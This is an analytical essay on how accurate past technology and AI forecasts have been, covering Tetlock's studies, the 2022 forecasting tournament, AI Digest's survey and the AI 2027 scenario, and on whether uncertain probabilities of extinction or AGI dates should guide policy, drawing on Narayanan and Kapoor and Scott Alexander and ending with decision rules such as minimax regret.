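Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. In 1964, forecasters expected automation to reach "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 but didn't explain what would qualify. Other forecasts were precise, but nobody had collected the data needed to check them. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so a success rate of 50% could mean good calibration or severe overconfidence. There was usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so it was hard to tell whether the questions were easy. Most forecasters also had little reason to be careful, since nobody seemed to plan to check their answers.

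Most of these problems affect even *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that is among the most respected in the field. It listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. A panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of these forecasts accurate. The panel gave its best ratings to forecasts such as the widespread use of computers in business, and its worst to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

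Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the list of innovations. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. If they had given each innovation a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. This interpretation is plausible but not certain, since Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to predict the future.

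Karnofsky takes a more favourable view in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to grade predictions from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers. Almost all the predictions looked at least thirty years ahead. Of those that the graders could call right or wrong, Isaac Asimov got 44% right, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the harder predictions, but Heinlein got only one of 17 right.

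Karnofsky concludes that people who make a reasonable effort can say something useful about the distant future, even if they are often overconfident. That may be enough to justify taking transformative AI seriously. But it doesn't help a funder whose choice depends on whether the chance of arrival within ten years is 20% or 70%, because an overconfident forecast would mislead her about that probability. Most of the writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned them each writer's average time horizon. The results therefore show more about whether these writers foresaw a technology than about whether they knew when it would arrive. *Futurism's Track Record* gives the impression, not based on a systematic survey, that futurists have been much better at judging what is feasible than when it will happen, and that they often expect it too soon.

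Grading is also quite subjective. Kurzweil's supporters credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu checked the predictions behind that claim and found 7%. Karnofsky cites two other assessments, both of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were rated true or weakly true as false or weakly false, but among those for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true by almost three to one.

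Tetlock and colleagues provide the best evidence because their forecasters gave probabilities on precise questions. They asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 whether particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and changes to national borders. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. The table compares the forecasters' Brier scores with those of a rule that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

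| Subject and range | Average-rate rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All these scores look much better than Open Philanthropy's 0.217, mainly because most countries didn't change, so "no" was usually the right answer. The nuclear specialists still did well compared with the rule. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. The specialists on borders did no better than other forecasters, and errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast over time.

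There is thin evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, and that those with an early advantage may keep it. The nuclear results depend on three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and only 15 of the forecasters were nuclear specialists. Tetlock and colleagues describe the questions as easy and the period as placid.

### Does any of this apply to AI?

These results are hard to apply to AI because it differs from the subjects that were tested. A forecaster in 1997 could ask which countries already had weapons programmes and expect most others to stay as they were. The AI Futures Project is forecasting how a quantity that grows several-fold a year will lead to an event that has never happened. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the nuclear specialists did better because bomb-building follows well-understood engineering principles, whereas changes to borders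 don't. A timeline forecast has to predict both chip production and whether governments will slow AI down. If Tetlock and colleagues are right, the predictions about chip production should be more accurate.

Companies release new models every few months, so an AI forecaster has the advantage of being able to test her predictions and correct her method several times before 2030. The more accurate predictors in Luu's sample tended to know their subject deeply and learn from their mistakes, though he picked them from memory because he already thought their records were good. But the feedback concerns benchmarks, revenue and the speed of research, and doesn't show what level of any of them is enough for the milestone.

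Changing definitions are a more serious problem for AI forecasts than they were for Tetlock's. When he and his colleagues counted India as a declared nuclear power ten years earlier, the five-year scores barely changed. A similar dispute over AGI could reverse the result. A forecast of a 90% chance of AGI by 2030 would score 0.01 under the definition of the scholars who think AGI has already arrived, but 0.81 under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition if no system has met it by then. One of Ord's proposed signs of transformation is that AI has become able to take over from humanity, and a commenter on Forethought's *Broad Timelines* expects people to argue for years about whether that has happened.

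These difficulties affect a forecast for 2050 much more than one for 2027. By the end of next year, anyone will be able to check whether a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher, provided the company discloses enough to apply the definition.

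## How well AI forecasts have done so far

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, so some predictions have had decades to come true. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 of them in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. More than a third put the date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala found no clear difference between experts' dates and other people's, or between recent predictions and older ones that had already failed.

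Until somebody builds human-level AI, every prediction that comes due will have been too early, and nobody can score the ones that are too late. The record would therefore look bad however accurate the remaining predictions turn out to be. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, Moravec's 1988 prediction of 2010 will have been 20 years too early and a prediction of 2100 will have been 70 years too late, but only Moravec's has failed so far.

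Forecasts of smaller steps, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue, come due sooner and can miss in either direction.

### Benchmark scores

Between June and October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 169 superforecasters and experts on particular threats took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later happened.

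| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models drove all four, so the evidence is probably closer to 3 to 1, the ratio from one typical question.

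Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. This may be partly because the experts were more optimistic about new technology in general, which helped them on AI but hurt them on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts' better AI forecasts may therefore have had little to do with special insight into AI.

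Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule. These comparisons cover all the subjects together, so they don't show how well a trend line would have predicted developments in AI.

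Respondents to a survey about 2025 had a much easier task because they only had to look one year ahead. AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends, collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents had some experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. Half the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

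| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

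These forecasts were good, although the one that looks most accurate involved some luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the top FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was about 30% below the final score, and the median from those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it. Pooling the two groups produced the nearly exact median forecast of 40%.

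Some forecasters missed the rise in scores on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, because they judged the tasks hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on such a test. On SWE-bench Verified, people expected fast progress because companies competed on that benchmark and its tasks suited reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is puzzled that scores didn't rise further.

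### Revenue, risk levels and public opinion

The same people were less accurate outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

An outdated starting point explains some of this error. AI Digest told respondents that revenue was $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4x growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The remaining error, about $8 billion, comes from underestimating growth, which was 4.8x.

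But respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it reached only 0.6%. This is a narrow measure of concern, since someone can worry a great deal about AI and still put the cost of living first.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, to which the median respondent had given only a 30% chance. Epoch AI says that many respondents doubted models could give much help to people without expertise. On these three questions, the medians' average Brier score is 0.26,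 about what answering 50% every time would have scored. A fourth question, on persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

Some respondents gave 80% intervals as well as medians. When Epoch AI's figures are pooled, about 81% of the intervals for the five benchmarks contained the actual result, close to the 80% that perfect calibration would give. Only 65% of the intervals for revenue and public concern did. A funder using this kind of forecast should probably trust its ranges for test scores more than its ranges for AI's effects on the economy or politics.

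### How much of AI 2027 has come true

The scenario *AI 2027* contained dozens of claims about 2025 and 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, graded the early ones in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and concluded that the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they added a note saying that newer data put the pace at about 75%.

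Roughly speaking:

pace = time the scenario allowed for a change ÷ time the change actually took

For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. AI 2027 predicted that the valuation would reach $500 billion in June, two months later, but it took until October, six months later. The valuation therefore grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

*AI 2027* has AI taking over coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. Dividing those 21 months by the pace of progress relative to the scenario gives a new date. At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would take over coding after 32 months, in December 2027, and at 75%, after 28 months, in August 2027. These dates assume a constant pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after allowing for that they put the takeover of coding in mid-2028.

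The 65% also depends on how the results are averaged. Grouping the predictions by subject and averaging the groups gave 58% to 66%. Weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A footnote in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* explains that seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors preferred to group by subject because they are less sure what a given amount of computing power can achieve than how much of it companies will have. That is a sensible reason, but someone who preferred equal weights could have reported 84% from the same data.

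Individual results varied widely:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, barely above its starting point of 72% and far short of the predicted 85%.
- The length of coding tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.
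- AI's speed-up of research was well behind, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of how large it was in early 2025.

The last result shows a weakness of the method. If the starting estimate was too high, the measured pace will be low even if the speed-up has grown as fast as predicted since then. The SWE-bench result may also deserve little weight. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog noted that OpenAI now considers the benchmark contaminated because models have seen some of the solutions in training, and that METR found software maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass the benchmark's tests.

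In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which metrics they used and how they averaged them. They had changed the set of predictions since February, so the new range doesn't show that AI progress had sped up. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, which included the poor SWE-bench result, and the late-2025 forecasts of computing power. They also left out a forecast of the largest Chinese company's computing budget because they had too little data.

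Lifland and colleagues made their biggest numerical error in forecasting how much the public would care about AI. They wonder whether they chose the wrong measure, because the survey they picked shows no change but AI seems to them much more prominent than a year earlier. They were also wrong about the Chinese government, which in their scenario brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and prioritizes acquiring computing power. They saw no sign of this. They were roughly right that Chinese models would trail the best American ones by about six months, and one analysis puts the gap at four months.

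Most of the other non-numerical predictions did well in February's grading, but the authors were marking their own work and many of the claims left room for judgement. For example, they had predicted that people would give coding agents instructions through workplace chat programs. They judged this right in spirit because agents were working more independently, though they didn't think those programs were being used especially heavily. They also admit that a passage about how companies train models described what companies were already doing. They did mark themselves down for expecting the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, when the real lead was two months at most.

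In February, AI's speed-up of research was well behind the scenario in *AI 2027*, but by November it seemed to be five months ahead, according to a calculation Lifland and colleagues made after METR's assessment of Anthropic. If METR is right, a reader who had used the February grading to move every date in the scenario later would have moved the most important one in the wrong direction.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a review from outside the author group, reached a similar but less precise verdict. It is only partly independent, because FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed to the original timelines forecast and had given the latest dates in it. The reviewer had found the scenario far-fetched in 2025, but a year later he saw many parallels with real events, such as models becoming good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic limiting its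 Mythos Preview model to about 40 organisations.

Some of these parallels are loose. In the scenario, the government sidelines individuals who sympathise with AI safety, and FutureSearch compares this to the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist a company, Anthropic, which a judge blocked. A long story about AI and government will resemble some of the news whatever happens, and FutureSearch's review doesn't include a count of the failed predictions, though it mentions China's absence. FutureSearch acknowledges that a story is hard to score. It moved its own median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

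### Task length in 2026

AI Digest repeated its survey for this year. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* was open to entries until 25 January, and the answers will be known in a few weeks. Some other forecasts for 2026 are already close enough to their deadlines to check.

In the survey wave that opened on 20 April, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record then was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. In 18 days the record had risen by more than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

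The experts' median forecast implies that task length would double about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate of the trend. A forecaster who applied METR's later estimate of 3.6 months to the same 1.5-hour starting point would have predicted about 7.6 hours.

It is hard to tell how far the record has risen since May. The August copy of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still has Mythos Preview as its latest addition, and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the test has too few long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published for METR on 20 November, gives new measurements from a larger set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, by these measurements, the best models can now finish tasks that take a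 person about a working week, and that task length is still doubling about every 3.6 months.

The week probably refers to 50% success, METR's usual headline figure. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about ten times the 80% horizon. If that ratio still holds, a 40-hour week at 50% corresponds to about 4 hours at 80%. Extending the May result at a doubling every 3.6 months instead gives an 80% horizon of about 14 hours by the end of December. The median expert's forecast was therefore almost certainly too low, but it isn't clear whether it was off by a little or by a factor of four.

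In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. A month later METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, compared with about five for the model that held the record when she made her forecast. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure by December would be over 100 hours. If the best models now manage about 40 hours, her January forecast was too low, but by less than she thought in March, since 40 hours was within the range she had considered plausible. Her revised guess was too high. The measurements are also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

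Cotra also forecast a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee gives OpenAI's September model a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If scores kept rising at the 15 points a year that Lifland and colleagues estimated in August, the record would be about 170 by the end of December. Cotra therefore seems to have been nearly right about this average of many benchmarks but far off on task length, despite working from the same evidence.

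### Whether the errors form a pattern

Forecasters may underestimate what AI can do and overestimate its effect on society. Epoch AI quotes a similar rule from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect.

AI forecasts have erred in both directions. The 2022 tournament and the LEAP panel underestimated AI's abilities, but respondents to AI Digest's survey were close on most benchmarks, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, at least until this autumn. Forecasters overestimated how much the American public and the Chinese government would react to AI. But they underestimated revenue by almost half, and customers presumably pay for AI because they find it useful.

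How each forecaster treated the recent trend better explains several of the misses. LEAP's experts gave a figure that matched an old, slower rate of growth. Many of AI Digest's respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year when it grew almost fivefold. *AI 2027* assumed that progress would accelerate, and most of its numbers were too high. If this explanation is right, a forecaster would have done well to extend the latest trend with little adjustment. But such a rule is easy to find in hindsight, and it would have failed this autumn if AI research has accelerated as much as METR thinks.

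There are also far fewer independent tests than questions. The tournament, the AI Digest survey, *AI 2027* and LEAP together supply about thirty scored predictions about AI, seven of which are forecasts of computing power from a single scenario. SWE-bench Verified and company revenue appear in both *AI 2027* and the AI Digest survey, and METR's task lengths appear in *AI 2027*, LEAP and Cotra's forecasts. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project says he also decided how AI Digest's questions resolved and chose the scoring method. All of these forecasts cover at most three years of the same boom, so a single fact about that boom, such as how much investors were willing to spend, could account for many of the results.

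None of this helps much in choosing between a forecast of 2027 and one of 2050. AI Digest's respondents were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030, but the AI Futures Project calls it naive to infer that AI is on course for 2030. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could be chance. Epoch AI explains that two people can agree that scores will rise quickly but disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, disagree in this way.

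The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar result over a longer range when it compared participants' accuracy on the 2022 tournament's 38 resolved questions with the risks they saw for humanity by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero. The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

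## Whether such uncertain probabilities should guide policy

A legislator who can't tell from the record whether to plan for 2027 or 2050 might decide to ignore the forecasts altogether. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommended something close to this in July 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They were writing about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and they objected only to governments acting on those estimates.

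Such estimates have since become common. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) observed that the term "P(doom)", the probability of doom, was suddenly mainstream. He cited Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who had put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10%.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. People can't decline a law the way they can decline a bookmaker's odds, so a government that restricts AI because of a probability must, unlike the bookmaker, be able to explain where the number came from. The forecaster could have based it on past frequencies, a theory or her own judgement.

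Insurers price a driver's policy from how often similar drivers have had accidents. The estimate depends on which drivers count as similar, but it might vary by only 20% or so. Political events are harder to classify. Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these comparisons whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

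A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

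The remaining basis for these probabilities is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the middle half of the experts gave extinction by AI before 2100 a chance of between 0.25% and 12%, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. The wording of the question can change estimates even more. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal quotes a survey in which college graduates gave a median of 2% for the same event. When the researchers mentioned that lightning kills one person in 300,000 and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

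Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record can't vouch for a forecaster's unexplained estimate of a very rare danger, because scoring can't detect exaggeration of such dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. Telling with 95% confidence which is better would take about a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score, or a trillion using the Brier score. The numbers are so large because only one event in a hundred in their example is rare enough for the 1% floor to matter, and even then the floor has almost no effect on the forecaster's score.

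They also suspect that the scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the high end of her range. This is one of their weaker arguments, because an estimate can be close to the high end of a forecaster's range without being exaggerated. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should say about 5%, the average of the two.

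Even a well-founded number might not help much. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower. They conclude that experts are expressing vague fears as precise numbers, and that officials lose this precision when they interpret the numbers.

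### Which objections apply to dates

Narayanan and Kapoor are more open to forecasts of AI milestones. They accept that we have some reason to trust a forecaster about the next milestone if she has predicted several well, because such events are neither unique nor rare.

Forecasters also have measured trends for computation, task length and revenue, so they have more past data than someone estimating the chance of extinction. But no past case shows how far a trend must go before the milestone arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same objection to forecasts that assume AI will need about as much computation as the brain, an assumption they consider far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation.

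The point about scoring concerns tiny probabilities, so it mostly doesn't apply to AI timelines. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to each of twenty milestones whose true probability is 20%. She expects twelve to happen, but only about four do, so her error is obvious. The probabilities that matter for AI timelines over the next decade are mostly in this middle range. However, this test requires many similar events, and transformative AI will arrive only once.

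Experts disagree about dates as much as they do about extinction. In Adamczewski's analysis of the AI Impacts survey, the most confident quarter of researchers gave full automation by 2048 at least 60 times the probability that the most sceptical quarter did. Among the middle half of the tournament's AI experts, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction was 48 times the lowest.

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that forecasts of AGI dates rely on poor definitions. In 2024 Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They think policymakers can learn very little from that measure.

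A commenter on their essay raised another difficulty. A government deciding whether to deflect asteroids needs to know the chance of an impact if nobody tries to prevent it. The equivalent for AI is hard to define, because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. Forecasts of dates have less of this problem, because a forecaster can assume that nobody deliberately slows development, as the AI Futures Project now does.

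The demand for public justification applies to the legislator but not to the student or a private funder. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts may well help companies and other private decision makers. Even from governments, they ask for less justification when the policy prepares for economic disruption. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they say a government needs an especially strong case when it restricts something because of harm that hasn't yet occurred, when the burden falls on people who wouldn't cause the harm themselves, and when it bypasses the normal process of making law. An emergency order against publishing powerful models would meet all three conditions, while funding to retrain workers would meet none.

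Narayanan and Kapoor support this higher standard with the history of encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed giving itself access to private communications, because it feared that criminals would use the technology. It later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example shows that precaution can hold back useful technology, but they also mention that Americans accepted broader FBI surveillance powers after terrorists began to use dynamite.

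They still list the 2024 essay among their foundational work in AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance*, but they now pay more attention to the speed of AI progress. On 10 November 2026, the day Lifland and colleagues published their forecast for 2027, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They say they take recursive self-improvement (AI automating AI research) seriously and want to test claims about it to get early warnings. In their first trials, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents wrote. They still expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology does. They haven't accepted the short timelines, but they are now collecting evidence that could change a timeline forecast.

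### The case for stating a number

Defenders of probabilities reply that a forecast without a number is still a guess. Words such as "unlikely" mean very different things to different readers. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on an unstated estimate when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Another commenter on AI as Normal Technology pointed out that the same uncertainty should make them less confident of that. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

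They could answer that the direction of an effect is sometimes easier to know than its size. We can be confident that seat belts save lives without knowing how many people will crash. But they would then have to show that restrictions on AI do harm whether powerful AI arrives early or late, which their critics dispute.

Numerical probabilities also make it possible to catch contradictions. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. She also gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that blacks out the country, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times her stated estimate. No one could have noticed the contradiction if she had only called the catastrophe "extremely unlikely" and the attack "a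 wake-up call".

Readers can also see how a numerical forecast changes as news comes in. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. Newspaper commentary in the same weeks was much harder to combine into a single view. Wars have many precedents, though, so this success is weak evidence of how well the same people can forecast AGI.

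These are good reasons for forecasters to publish their probabilities and reasoning, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't ask them to stop. But these reasons don't justify basing a costly law on a probability alone.

### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

People who reject a forecast often plan as if nothing unusual will happen. Scott Alexander named this mistake in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that a situation is too uncertain to predict and conclude that it will be fine. Alexander says that people reasoned this way about AI timelines for years, although an event nobody can date may be close.

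He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do. To Cowen, extinction caused by AI is a distant possibility like every other imagined future, so society should go ahead with the technology. Alexander struggled to find a strong version of this argument and considered three:

- Inventions almost never threaten humanity, so we should assume that AI won't. Alexander replies that someone could just as well count the times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which would make the danger look close to certain. Choosing between these comparisons takes an argument, and Cowen gave none.
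- Extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is about 1%. But anyone can lower that figure by inventing more outcomes, and nothing makes them equally likely.
- Without proof, we should treat the chance as zero. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the coronavirus pandemic that there was no evidence of spread between people, when nobody had yet looked.

Cowen also made a better point, which these replies don't answer. Describing how the world could end is easier than describing how millions of people would adapt and keep it going, so people may become more pessimistic the longer they reason about the future.

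Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty, which assigns a 50% chance to any statement you know nothing about, also has problems. Applied to dates, it would give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and also a 50% chance by 2040. That leaves no chance that it arrives in the decade between, so knowing nothing about when AGI will arrive doesn't justify either an early or a late timeline.

titotal describes the opposite error from the one Alexander attacks. Asked about a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years, an imaginary friend says that he knows little about volcanoes and that it would be overconfident to rule one out, so he answers 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. A person can be very unsure of an exact probability and still have good reason to think it is tiny.

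Refusing to forecast doesn't help the legislator, because doing nothing also rests on a forecast. If she puts off a law until the end of 2028, she accepts the chance that the milestone arrives first, which was 22% in the invented forecast. She doesn't have to write the number down, but waiting is sensible only if the chance is low enough, given the law's drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor would place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but powerful AI could still arrive before anyone has met that burden.

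### Choosing without a trusted probability

Decision theorists have developed several methods for people who don't trust a single probability. The table applies them to three policies, with invented scores for how much good each would do overall. The probabilities in the column headings come from the invented forecast.

| Policy | Arrival by end of 2028 (22%) | Arrival 2029–2036 (48%) | Arrival after 2036 (30%) | Expected value | Greatest regret |
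|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licensing now | 60 | 10 | −30 | 9 | 60 |
| Build the capacity to regulate | 20 | 25 | 10 | 19 | 40 |
| Wait for better evidence | −20 | 40 | 30 | 24 | 80 |

Strict licensing does the most good if AI arrives soon, but if it arrives late, the rules will have held back useful products for years. Waiting gives legislators time to write a better law, but AI could arrive before they finish it.

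Expected value weights each score by its probability. For waiting, this is 0.22 × (−20) + 0.48 × 40 + 0.30 × 30, or about 24, the highest of the three options.

Regret is the difference between a policy's score and the best score available for the same arrival date. If AI arrives by the end of 2028, the regret from waiting is 60 − (−20) = 80. A legislator who minimises her greatest regret chooses to build capacity, which never falls more than 40 points short of the best policy. This rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, needs no probabilities.

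She could also use a range of probabilities. Suppose she will say only that the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is between 10% and 40%, and keeps the other two periods in the same proportion to each other. As that chance rises from 10% to 40%, the expected value of waiting falls from 31 to 14 and that of licensing rises from 1 to 21, while that of building capacity stays at about 19. The range doesn't rule out any policy, since waiting is best at the low end and licensing at the high end. If she wants the highest expected value she can be sure of, she builds capacity.

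Robust decision making, which RAND Corporation researchers developed for long-range planning, is a method for finding a policy that does tolerably well across many scenarios. Analysts test a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, find the conditions in which it fails, revise it and test it again. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor favour the same general idea, calling for policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

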